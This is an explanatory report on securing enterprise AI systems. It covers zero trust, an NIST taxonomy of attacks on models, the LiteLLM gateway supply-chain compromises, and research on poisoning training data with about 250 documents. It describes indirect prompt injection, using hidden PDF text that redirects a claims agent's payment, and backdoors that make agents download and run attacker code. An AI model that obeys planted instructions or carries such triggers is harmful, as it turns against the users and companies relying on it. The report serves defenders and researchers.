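# Redesigning enterprise security to protect AI models, data pipelines and computing infrastructure

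## What enterprises have to protect, and how their security was built before AI

Enterprise security keeps an organisation's information and systems usable by the people who should have them and out of reach of everyone else. Practitioners usually split this goal into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the asset), integrity (nobody can alter it without permission) and availability (it works when someone needs it). An organisation's security architecture is the arrangement of identities, controls, monitoring and trust boundaries that serves these goals. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, so the system has to check them there.

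Companies built these architectures around databases, email, payroll and laptops. Many now also build or run AI models, which bring assets that the older designs did not account for. These include model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and agents (AI systems that use tools to act on behalf of a user or team). The old threats also remain, since an attacker with a stolen password doesn't need a sophisticated attack on the model.

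### One claim, followed through the system

A fictional insurer has an AI claims assistant. A claims handler there has a burst-pipe claim open, with a repair estimate the customer uploaded as a PDF. The handler asks the assistant to check whether the policy covers the damage and, if it does, to draft the reply and set up the payment.

The question goes first to an AI gateway, software that routes the company's requests to many AI models and holds the credentials for them. The insurer uses an outside provider's model for general writing and its own model for claims, so the gateway holds credentials for both. The gateway also limits how many requests each user can send. Red Hat, an enterprise software company, treats that limit as a security control in its reference design for AI systems, because some attacks need many queries to reconstruct a model or the data behind it.

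The gateway passes the request to the model server, which holds the weights in memory and computes the answer. The application puts a system prompt before the handler's question, with standing instructions from the insurer's developers, such as a limit on what the assistant may promise. Red Hat advises isolating the server software, at least in a container (an isolated environment on the machine), because it handles untrusted input and might load a malicious model file.

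The weights contain nothing about this customer, so the application searches the insurer's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These searches readily find files, including those whose permissions were set carelessly, so Red Hat recommends that the application retrieve only documents the person asking is allowed to open. A handler who cannot open the fraud investigators' notes should not get a summary of them either.

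The model then uses tools by including requests in its output, first to look up the customer's bank details and later to queue a payment. The assistant is an agent because the surrounding program carries out each request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again until the job is finished.

The insurer's data scientists built the claims model by downloading a model from a public hub and fine-tuning it (training it further) on ten years of settled claims. The original developer had trained that model on text from across the web. Both training runs depended on open-source packages, and the insurer used a rented cluster of specialised processors for its run. The AI pipeline is this chain of data collection, training, testing, packaging and deployment.

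| Asset | If outsiders can read it | If someone alters it | If it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and its keys | They can use every model and service the keys open | Requests go to a server of the attacker's choosing | Every AI application in the company stops at once |
| Model server | Customers' details leak out of the prompts | Answers come from a substituted model | Handlers go back to working by hand |
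| Company documents | Customer files and fraud notes leak | The assistant cites terms the policy does not contain | Answers lose their basis in the actual policy |
| Tools | Bank details leak | Money goes to the wrong account | Approved claims wait unpaid |
| Training data | Claimants' records leak | The next model learns the attacker's lesson | The insurer cannot retrain, or trace a fault |
| Model weights | Anyone with a copy can run the model | Hidden behaviour reaches every user | The insurer has to restore or retrain |
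| Software packages | Little, since most of the code is public | The attacker's code runs wherever the package does | Builds and updates fail |
| Training cluster | Data and weights leak together | Altered jobs produce altered models | Training stops |

Integrity failures may well be worse for this insurer than leaks, because an altered model can repeat its error on every claim it handles. Data protection nevertheless tends to focus on leaks.

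### From the guarded perimeter to zero trust

For decades, the standard design was a guarded network perimeter. Firewalls separated the office network from the internet, remote staff connected through a virtual private network (VPN), and internal systems accepted most requests from other internal machines. This works until an attacker gets in, through a phishing email or an unpatched server, and can start trying other machines from inside the network. The perimeter also covers less and less of what a company uses. The insurer's outside model provider, its rented cluster and the public model hub all lie beyond it.

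Google gave up on the idea. In 2014 it described BeyondCorp, a design in which sitting on the office network earned an employee no extra access. Google kept an inventory of company devices, gave each managed device a certificate and put a proxy in front of its internal applications. For every request, an access engine checked who the user was and what state the device was in, so employees could work from a café without a VPN. (Google has since designed a successor, Beyond Zero, which authorises individual actions by people and by agents.)

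In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance many companies follow, set out the general form of this approach, known as zero trust, in its Special Publication 800-207. Zero trust grants access by checking identity, device and context at each request, rather than network location. NIST's model separates access decisions from their enforcement. The policy decision point contains a policy engine, which grants or denies access, and a policy administrator, which passes the decision to the policy enforcement point. The enforcement point sits in front of the resource and opens, monitors or cuts the connection accordingly.

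When the handler opens the burst-pipe file, the enforcement point holds the request while the decision point evaluates it. According to NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft practice guide, the evaluation can draw on the user's identity, role and location, whether the user's behaviour is consistent, the device's health and credentials, and the sensitivity of the resource. If the request meets the policy, the system creates a protected session and keeps reassessing the risk while the session lasts. If the handler's laptop fails a malware check during the session, the handler can lose access immediately.

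All of this depends on least privilege, which means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs. Even a flawless identity check achieves little if everyone who passes it can open every file. Zero trust also takes years to put in place. According to SecurityWeek, NIST describes it as a set of principles and suggests adopting them incrementally, with old and new arrangements running side by side. A company adding AI today may well still be partway through that change.

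Zero trust can keep strangers off the claims assistant's model server and handlers out of the fraud notes, but it only controls who may reach which resource. Suppose the customer's PDF contains white text on a white background instructing the assistant to pay a different account. The resulting payment request would pass every check, because the assistant has a valid identity, runs on a healthy server and has permission to queue payments.

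### What is different about AI systems

The white text can work because models do not reliably separate instructions from data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, trace many of the weaknesses in language-model applications to this fact. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text separately, but a language model receives the system prompt, the handler's question and the customer's PDF as one run of text. Training the model to give some parts priority makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out.

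Vassilev and colleagues accept that current mitigations do not stop every technique. They suggest that developers assume injection is possible and design around it, for example by using several models with different permissions. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced its own mathematical proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The agency presents the proof as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously. For the insurer, this means that a clean test before launch cannot prove the system is secure.

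Weights are valuable and easy to copy. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A company can't recall a copied model the way it can change a stolen password. The thief can run it with no gateway or logs, retrain it to remove its refusals, and search in private for inputs that fool it. Copying a model by querying it is much harder. Researchers cited by Vassilev and colleagues used queries to recover the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models, which is far short of a working copy. Anyone can download the model the insurer started from, so a thief would gain whatever ten years of claims added to it, including any customer details it memorised.

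A model's behaviour also depends on data from outsiders. Vassilev and colleagues write that in most cases no single organisation controls all the data used to train a large general-purpose model, and that a dataset is often just a list of links to other people's servers. In their view, this challenges the classic definition of the "corporate cybersecurity perimeter". An attacker may be able to buy some of the web domains on such a list and replace their content. Dataset publishers can issue cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader confirm that a file has not changed since the publisher recorded it. Hashes don't protect against a page that was already malicious at that point.

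The insurer also cannot simply inspect the model it downloaded. An engineer can often audit open-source code but cannot read model weights in the same way, and researchers have shown that hidden behaviours can survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

Finally, AI software concentrates credentials. The gateway holds keys to every model provider, the agent's tools hold database accounts and payment rights, and training jobs hold access to storage. Of the four properties, this is the least specific to AI. Password vaults and build servers have long had the same problem, and the known remedies carry over. Red Hat recommends short-lived tokens in place of fixed API keys, and least privilege for plugins, users and services. A stolen token that expires within an hour is of little use the next day, but short lifetimes don't stop an attacker inside the gateway from collecting each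 new token as it arrives.

### NIST's names for the attacks

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of its taxonomy, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agentic systems and adds an index of attacks on them. It uses the term "SI" because a White House executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, legal definitions stay unchanged for now. The draft builds on the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, which is the source of the definitions that follow. The final text of the new edition may word them differently.

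Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity or compromise privacy, which in this field includes the secrecy of the model itself. With generative models, an attacker may also seek misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. The researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker controls, which defenders will probably find more practical because it shows which trust boundary needs a check.

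An attacker who controls part of the training data can carry out data poisoning. Targeted poisoning aims to change the model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes the model perform a chosen behaviour whenever the input contains a particular pattern. For example, a fraud ring could file small, honest claims for years, each containing the same odd phrase, wait for the insurer to train a model on them, and then use the phrase in a large false claim.

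An attacker who controls a model can alter its parameters directly, which is called model poisoning. For example, the attacker can upload a doctored model to a public hub. This is also a supply-chain attack, which means compromising a supplier's software, data or model to reach its users.

Prompt injection exploits systems that combine untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In a direct injection, the attacker is the system's own user, while in an indirect one, the attacker plants text in a document, email or web page that the system later takes in, as with the white text in the PDF. Indirect injection often harms the user, who has only asked a question.

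Some attacks need only the ability to send inputs and see what comes back:

- A jailbreak is a prompt meant to circumvent restrictions on a model's output.
- Prompt extraction reveals the system prompt or other hidden text in the model's context.
- Training data extraction recovers records from the training set, while membership inference establishes only whether a given record was in it. For an insurer even that can be a breach, since it may reveal that a named person made a claim.
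- Model extraction yields details of a model's architecture or parameters.
- Evasion means altering an input slightly so that the model misjudges it, such as a damage photograph with changes too small for a human assessor to notice.
- An energy-latency attack uses inputs that drive up computing time and power consumption.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying platforms to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. It therefore excludes stealing the gateway's keys, accessing an unprotected cluster and copying weights off a disk. But they also cite studies of real vulnerabilities, which suggest that security works best when it covers the full attack surface, including software, networks and storage. NIST is addressing this wider scope in separate drafts of a profile and a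 set of control overlays. An insurer that defended its model against every attack in the taxonomy could still lose the weights to someone with an administrator's password.

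## The LiteLLM compromises: securing the software that AI systems are built from

In March and October 2026, attackers stole credentials from companies that use AI by putting malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source AI gateway, rather than by attacking a model. Users installed the code as an ordinary update. The March attack began in a security scanner. In October, the malicious version came from the release pipeline that LiteLLM's developer, a company of the same name, had rebuilt in response to the March attack.

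### What the gateway does with the keys

LiteLLM gives programs one interface to more than 100 models from different providers. Suppose the insurer from the burst-pipe example runs it as a gateway. The claims application sends each request with a key issued by the gateway. The gateway checks that key, its permissions and its remaining budget, then retrieves the insurer's real provider key from its own database and forwards the request. The claims application never holds the provider key, so a leak from the application does less damage.

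Besides the provider keys, the gateway needs a database password, credentials for any tools that agents reach through it, and often some rights in the company's cloud account. Williams (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, calls such a layer a natural place for secrets to accumulate. Developers also use LiteLLM as a library in their own programs, and some agent frameworks install it automatically, so it is on laptops and build machines whose owners may never have heard of it.

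### From a scanner to two malicious releases

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free scanner that software projects run to find known vulnerabilities. They belonged to TeamPCP, a group that had been hiding malicious code in open-source tools and extorting the victims since late 2025, according to *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026). On 19 March the group used a hijacked service account to publish a malicious Trivy release. It also moved 75 of the 76 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service to malicious code, according to Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. A tag is a label that anyone with write access can move, so a project that requested an old, trusted version by its tag received the attackers' code.

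LiteLLM ran Trivy as a safety check in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes each version. According to *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the pipeline fetched Trivy without specifying a version and so picked up the poisoned one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and the long-lived credentials for publishing releases were stored there as ordinary variables. The scanner could therefore read a token it didn't need, the one for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages.

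At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon after. They didn't change LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malware. In the first version they hid the malware in the gateway's server program. In the second they also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM. The malware gathered cloud credentials, database passwords and the SSH keys that engineers use to log in to servers, then sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's.

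The malware also had a bug that made it start process after process until the machine crashed, which is how engineers noticed it, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*. The official advisory, which Openwall (2026) carried on its security mailing list, credits the report to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch.

PyPI's *Incident Report* puts the total exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads in that time. PyPI received the first report of the problem 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and its administrators took another 1 hour 12 minutes to quarantine the package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the servers and breaks the interval into steps, and Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* independently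 puts the exposure at two hours or more. LiteLLM's advice was more cautious than its estimate, warning that anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 might be affected.

PyPI also estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs took the newest version automatically. Users install LiteLLM about 15 to 20 million times a week. The midpoint of that range works out to about 260,000 installs over 152 minutes, and the 119,000 malicious downloads are 46% of that. The ends of the range give 39% and 53%.

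This estimate is rough because it assumes a constant install rate around the clock, and the attack fell on a Tuesday during European office hours. With Sonatype's figure of three million downloads a day, the share would be closer to 38%. One victim can also account for many downloads, because a build server that starts afresh for every job can download the same package many times a day. Still, a very large share of installs evidently ran whatever code was newest on PyPI.

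### Pinning and waiting

Either of two ordinary settings would have kept both releases out.

Pinning means asking for one exact version of a package. A lock file pins everything an application installs, including the packages that its packages need, and records a hash of each file. The installer then rejects any file that doesn't match. An install from a lock file written before the malicious versions existed could not fetch them. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` produces only a list of version numbers, which gives weaker protection. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, was unaffected in March because its build pinned its dependencies. In *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability*, LangWatch, which makes monitoring tools for AI applications, says its lock files protected it too. This is the company's own account, but the mechanism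 is simple enough to make it believable.

Like any hash check, a lock file doesn't prove that the code was safe when the user recorded its hash. A developer who updated the file at noon on 24 March would have pinned the malicious version.

A waiting period, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, helps here. The installer ignores any release younger than a set age, such as three days. The malicious versions were gone about 69 hours before a three-day rule would have allowed the installer to use them.

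Waiting works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, and in March a bug in the attackers' own code helped people find it. Without that bug, the malware might have lasted longer than two and a half hours. Waiting also depends partly on other people installing updates first. If everyone waits, fewer machines crash and fewer users complain, so malware could take longer to find. But much of the detection doesn't rely on victims. Researchers scan new uploads, and Sonatype, which sells automated detection tools, says they blocked the two versions within seconds. For most updates, a three-day wait seems an easy precaution.

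Waiting to install a new release is riskier when it contains a security patch. PyPI advises combining the wait with vulnerability scanning, and two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default. Pressure to patch quickly is also growing. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) write in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that anyone can now point an AI model at a new release and have it identify the flaw that the release fixes. They assume that attacks, which used to begin when the company published an advisory, now begin when a fix appears.

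LiteLLM responded by releasing fixes for the worst flaws privately first. On 6 October it finished a patch for a flaw that could let an outsider become an administrator of gateways running under an enterprise licence. It offered the patched version to those customers through a private registry and did not publish it until 27 October. The embargo ran a week longer than planned because the company struggled to make sure that customers knew about the fix and had installed it. The company also had to build, test and publish every release twice, while already issuing far more bug fixes for older versions than usual.

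### What happened to the stolen credentials

Williams cites researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, who saw attackers test which stolen secrets worked within as little as 24 hours and then explore the accounts those secrets unlocked.

The attackers also used stolen credentials to carry out further attacks. Krebs quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who describes a cycle in which TeamPCP poisons a tool that programmers use, steals credentials from their machines, and uses those to poison the tools that these programmers make. PyPI traces malicious releases of another package, telnyx, to the Trivy compromise as well. Trend Micro followed the campaign across five software ecosystems and concluded that it did not specifically target AI. LiteLLM was still a valuable target because its users stored AI and cloud keys.

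eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen material that surfaced in August, found by the security firm Hudson Rock. It held 433,909 files, of which 118,829 were dumps from the machines that run build jobs, and Hudson Rock tied them to 2,488 business domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline figure looks wrong, because it almost exactly matches the number of files in the archive and one pipeline can leave many files.

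The organisation count is also less certain than it looks. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, reports more than 1,000 compromised organisations across the whole TeamPCP campaign, which is fewer than CloudSEK's figure for LiteLLM alone. The two figures probably measure different things. A company's domain can appear in stolen files because a supplier held a password for one of its systems, even if nobody broke into the company itself. The archive supports a count of up to about 2,500 organisations with exposed data, but nobody has shown that attackers got into all of them.

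TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested a few of the keys nearly five months after the theft and found that some still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

On 26 August, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with a total of 14 offences. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police allege both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP. The charges remain allegations, and no public evidence links TeamPCP to the attack that followed in October.

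### The rebuilt pipeline

After the March compromise, LiteLLM paused releases for a week. It hired the forensic firm Mandiant and the security testers Veria Labs, and replaced its keys. It also rebuilt its pipeline "from scratch", according to its *v1.83.0* release notes.

The new pipeline ran security scans and tests in isolated environments. Dholakia writes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that the company also moved publishing into a separate repository, further from the code that runs during testing. In this design, a poisoned scanner can still falsify its own results, but it has no access to publishing credentials.

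The stored PyPI token was also removed. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme, a package's owner registers which build workflow (a script of automated steps) may publish it. When the workflow runs, the build service confirms the workflow's identity, and PyPI issues a short-lived token.

LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images with cosign. A signature lets users check that the holder of a particular private key approved the image and that nobody has changed it since. The company planned to add build provenance, a verifiable record of how a pipeline made a release and from what source. LiteLLM promised that this would let users "independently verify that a release came from us".

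On 21 October a malicious release did come from them. The company's root-cause report, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traces it to May, when somebody committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code changes and submit them to GitHub. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

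On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The agents needed a GitHub token to submit their changes, and the developers had given them one that belonged to the owner of the company's entire GitHub organisation. A service account with access to a few repositories would have been enough. GitHub also treated this kind of token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it did not require another check before sensitive actions.

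The attacker now had owner's rights over all of LiteLLM's repositories and added workflows to side branches. These workflows copied out whatever secrets the build system could read, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker then tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off and pushed the change.

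Publishing still required approval. Normally one authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, approves it. But that same week the company had relaxed the rule to keep up with an unusual number of bug-fix releases, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token could have removed the device requirement anyway, and they think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave less suspicious logs. The relaxed rule therefore probably helped the attacker avoid notice but wasn't necessary for the attack.

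The pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC, which was 4:40 a.m. at the company. Staff found out shortly before 13:00, and the release was off PyPI by 13:23. The infected Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because colleagues had to wake the people who had access to the registry.

This time the official Docker image did not protect users, because the pipeline had put the malware inside it. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the labels that pointed to infected images, including "latest" and "main-stable", which many operators use so that they don't have to choose a version. The malware read provider keys from the gateway's database, and also took browser passwords and the tokens of AI coding tools. Enterprise customers on the company's private release were not affected.

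Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals do this to use expensive models at someone else's cost, a practice known as LLMjacking. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

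### What each control proves

| Control | What it establishes | Against the March attack | Against the October attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | The code is what the user recorded earlier | Keeps the release out | Keeps the release out |
| Three-day wait | Nobody has removed the release in three days | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| Isolated build stages | One step cannot read another's secrets | Hides the publishing token from the scanner | Little help, since the attacker had owner's rights over every repository |
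| Short-lived publishing credentials | The registered workflow made the upload | Leave no stored token to steal | No help, since the registered workflow did make the upload |
| Signature | The key's holder approved this exact file | Missing from the attackers' upload, if anyone checks | Valid on the malicious file |
| Build provenance | Which process made the file, and from what source | Missing from the upload, if anyone checks | Might expose the foreign source repository, if the record names it |

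The two controls that work in both columns are the ones that users set for themselves. Everything else in the table depends on the supplier's pipeline staying honest, which it did not in October. A valid signature on a malicious file is still useful to investigators, because it tells them that the supplier's own system produced it. For a customer deciding whether to install, it was worse than useless if it encouraged them to skip the wait. (Signatures on model files have the same limit.)

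LiteLLM acknowledges that its March reforms did not prevent the October attack. Most of them worked as intended, and the approval rules in the release repository stopped the first attempt. But although the company had removed powerful long-lived credentials from publishing, it left an even more powerful one in an experimental agent tool outside the hardened pipeline. As in March, a program that needed only a small permission could read a credential with a very large one.

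LiteLLM first removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account that it knew to be clean, and started revoking all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers. It replaced its signing key on 23 October, and since 15 November it has signed releases without a stored key. In this keyless method, cosign obtains a short-lived certificate that names the signing workflow, and the user checks that name. The verification command in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) requires the certificate to name the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository.

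This is an improvement because there is no key to steal. It probably would not have stopped the October release, though, because the attacker ran the company's real release workflow, and a certificate naming that workflow would have been correct. The approval account locked to an office device is closer to what LiteLLM needed, provided that no token left in another system can turn it off.

### Whether to centralise the keys

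A gateway lets the insurer replace a provider key in one place without changing the applications, and cut off a single application by cancelling the key that the gateway issued to it. After two compromises in seven months, a security team might reasonably want to drop the gateway and give each application its own provider keys. That would limit what an attacker gets from one theft, but it would also scatter copies of keys across settings files, laptops and build systems. The keys that Beaumont found still working suggest that companies keep track of such copies poorly.

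The gateway also gives the insurer one record of who sent what to which model. This matters more once several departments share an agent, because the provider would otherwise see only one customer. LiteLLM can link each request from a shared agent to the person who started it, apply that person's permissions and charge the right department's budget. A budget also limits the damage from a stolen gateway key. However, a thief with a stolen provider key can bypass the gateway, so the insurer should set spending limits with the provider as well.

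These benefits depend on the gateway being secure, and many gateways are not. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. Of these, 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. Hundreds also had a flaw, in the part that connects agents to tools, that opened a session for anyone who presented a made-up token. Another flaw let a logged-in attacker run code with full control of the machine. The sample excludes gateways on private networks, which may well be better run.

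LiteLLM has published many security notices for 2026. One flaw allowed SQL injection in the code that checks API keys. Another caused the gateway, under some settings, to write users' credentials to its logs in plain text, where anyone with access to the logs could read them. This weakens the case for central logging.

A company with one application and one model provider probably shouldn't use a gateway, because it would be taking on a large, fast-changing program to manage a single key. For a company like the insurer, with many applications and several providers, the gateway still looks worth having if the security team treats it like a password vault. That means keeping it off the public internet, installing only locked versions that are at least a few days old, and running separate gateways for groups that don't need each other's keys.

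Restricting a gateway's outbound connections would also have blunted both attacks. A gateway needs to reach its model providers, its tools and very little else, and both versions of the malware sent what they stole to a domain that no gateway has reason to contact. If a firewall allows connections only to a short list of approved addresses, the malware can still read every key in the database but can't send them out. This rule is harder to apply to developers' laptops and build machines, which download from many sites and probably received many of the 119,000 copies from March.

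## The 250-document poisoning experiment: securing training data and model files

A company that installed a malicious version of LiteLLM could uninstall it and replace its keys. Data poisoning is harder to undo because the model has already learned from the bad documents, and the surest remedy is to retrain it without them. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions reported that an attacker may need very few such documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights).

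### What the researchers did

Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of a real text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by a long run of random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A model that learned from these documents would write normally until a prompt contained the trigger, and then produce gibberish. Anthropic says the team chose this fairly harmless effect partly because they could measure it directly, without training the model further for a particular task.

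The team trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently in training. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

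The researchers then gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The attack did not work on any of them with 100 documents.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

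The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the largest model was trained on, or one token in roughly 620,000. For the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens, the same number of documents made up 0.0035%.

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that were right, larger models would be safer because attackers would have to plant far more text. Poisoning 0.0035% of the largest model's data would have taken about 5,400 documents, and poisoning 0.1% would have taken about 155,000. If the number needed stays near 250, a developer who doubles the training set gives attackers twice as many places to plant text without requiring them to write more. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from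 fewer examples, which may offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the data.

The insurer from the burst-pipe example fine-tunes a model rather than training one from scratch, so a smaller experiment in the same study is more relevant to it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German when the input contained a trigger. They used sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in all three, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the success rate above 80%. The fraud ring could plausibly file 90 claims containing its odd phrase, but it would have less control than the researchers, who wrote both the questions and the answers. The ring writes only the claims and depends on the insurer to approve them.

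### How far the result carries

The experiment tested only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and its largest models had 13 billion parameters, which is small next to today's leading models. The researchers also did not put the 72 models through the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. They tried something similar on the German-switching backdoor, training models to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost vanished from an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and its success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This test makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the defender knew exactly which behaviour to train away.

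*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour against a more realistic defence. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The largest model did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads.

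So later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. But these results came from poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or about half a million documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string triggered the backdoor on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. For this kind of behaviour, 250 documents look like far too few, at least in models of this size.

The number of poisoned documents needed is not always fixed. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden favorable bias toward a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. The outcome depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, with 2,000 in a set of 5,000 working as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Perhaps the percentage matters here because more of the other training data affects a general attitude than affects a rare trigger.

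An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of doing this by posting comments on web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, 71.9% of comments remained after the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed a typical set of quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page. They estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

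That estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. By their own count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account. Their simulated comments also averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the original experiment. When they trained models to prefer one brand over another, later training removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. Hu and colleagues found instead that backdoors grew stronger as models grew, so the effect of size may depend on what the attacker plants.

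Public training data already contains some deliberately bad text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use to waste crawlers' time or feed them errors. They found 564 such documents in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and one in FineWeb, a filtered dataset ready for training. These tools aren't known to plant backdoors, but documents written to plant one would enter the data by the same route.

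### Following one document through the controls

The main official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency wrote in May 2025 with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Suppose the insurer wants to add discussions from public insurance forums to its training data, and somebody has posted one of the experiment's 250 documents there.

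The agencies first advise organisations to use authoritative sources as far as possible. Organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly are advised not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. A list of approved sources that excluded open forums would keep the document out without anyone having to recognise it as poisoned. This is probably the best control available for a company that needs a narrow model, but a developer of general-purpose models can't be so selective. The list also doesn't help against the fraud ring, because its claims reach the insurer through the normal claims process.

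Next, the insurer should check hashes as it downloads a dataset. This guards against attackers who buy expired web domains that the dataset links to. The agencies estimate that buying them can cost as little as $60 for one large image dataset. But hashes won't catch the forum post, because a crawled page has no trusted original to compare it with.

The agencies then recommend storing the data in a signed, append-only database. Staff can add a new version of an item but can't silently overwrite the old one, and whoever makes a change signs it. Before each training run, the system checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the team stops the run and audits the data. This protects approved data from a later intruder or a dishonest employee, but the forum post still passes because nobody has altered it.

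The agencies also want no single party to be able to manipulate data without leaving a trace. One way is to have one person collect the data and another approve it, with neither having the access to do both. This makes tampering harder for a corrupt insider, but it's a weak way to find a rare document. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned, an approver who reads 1,000 at random has only about a 22% chance of seeing at least one.

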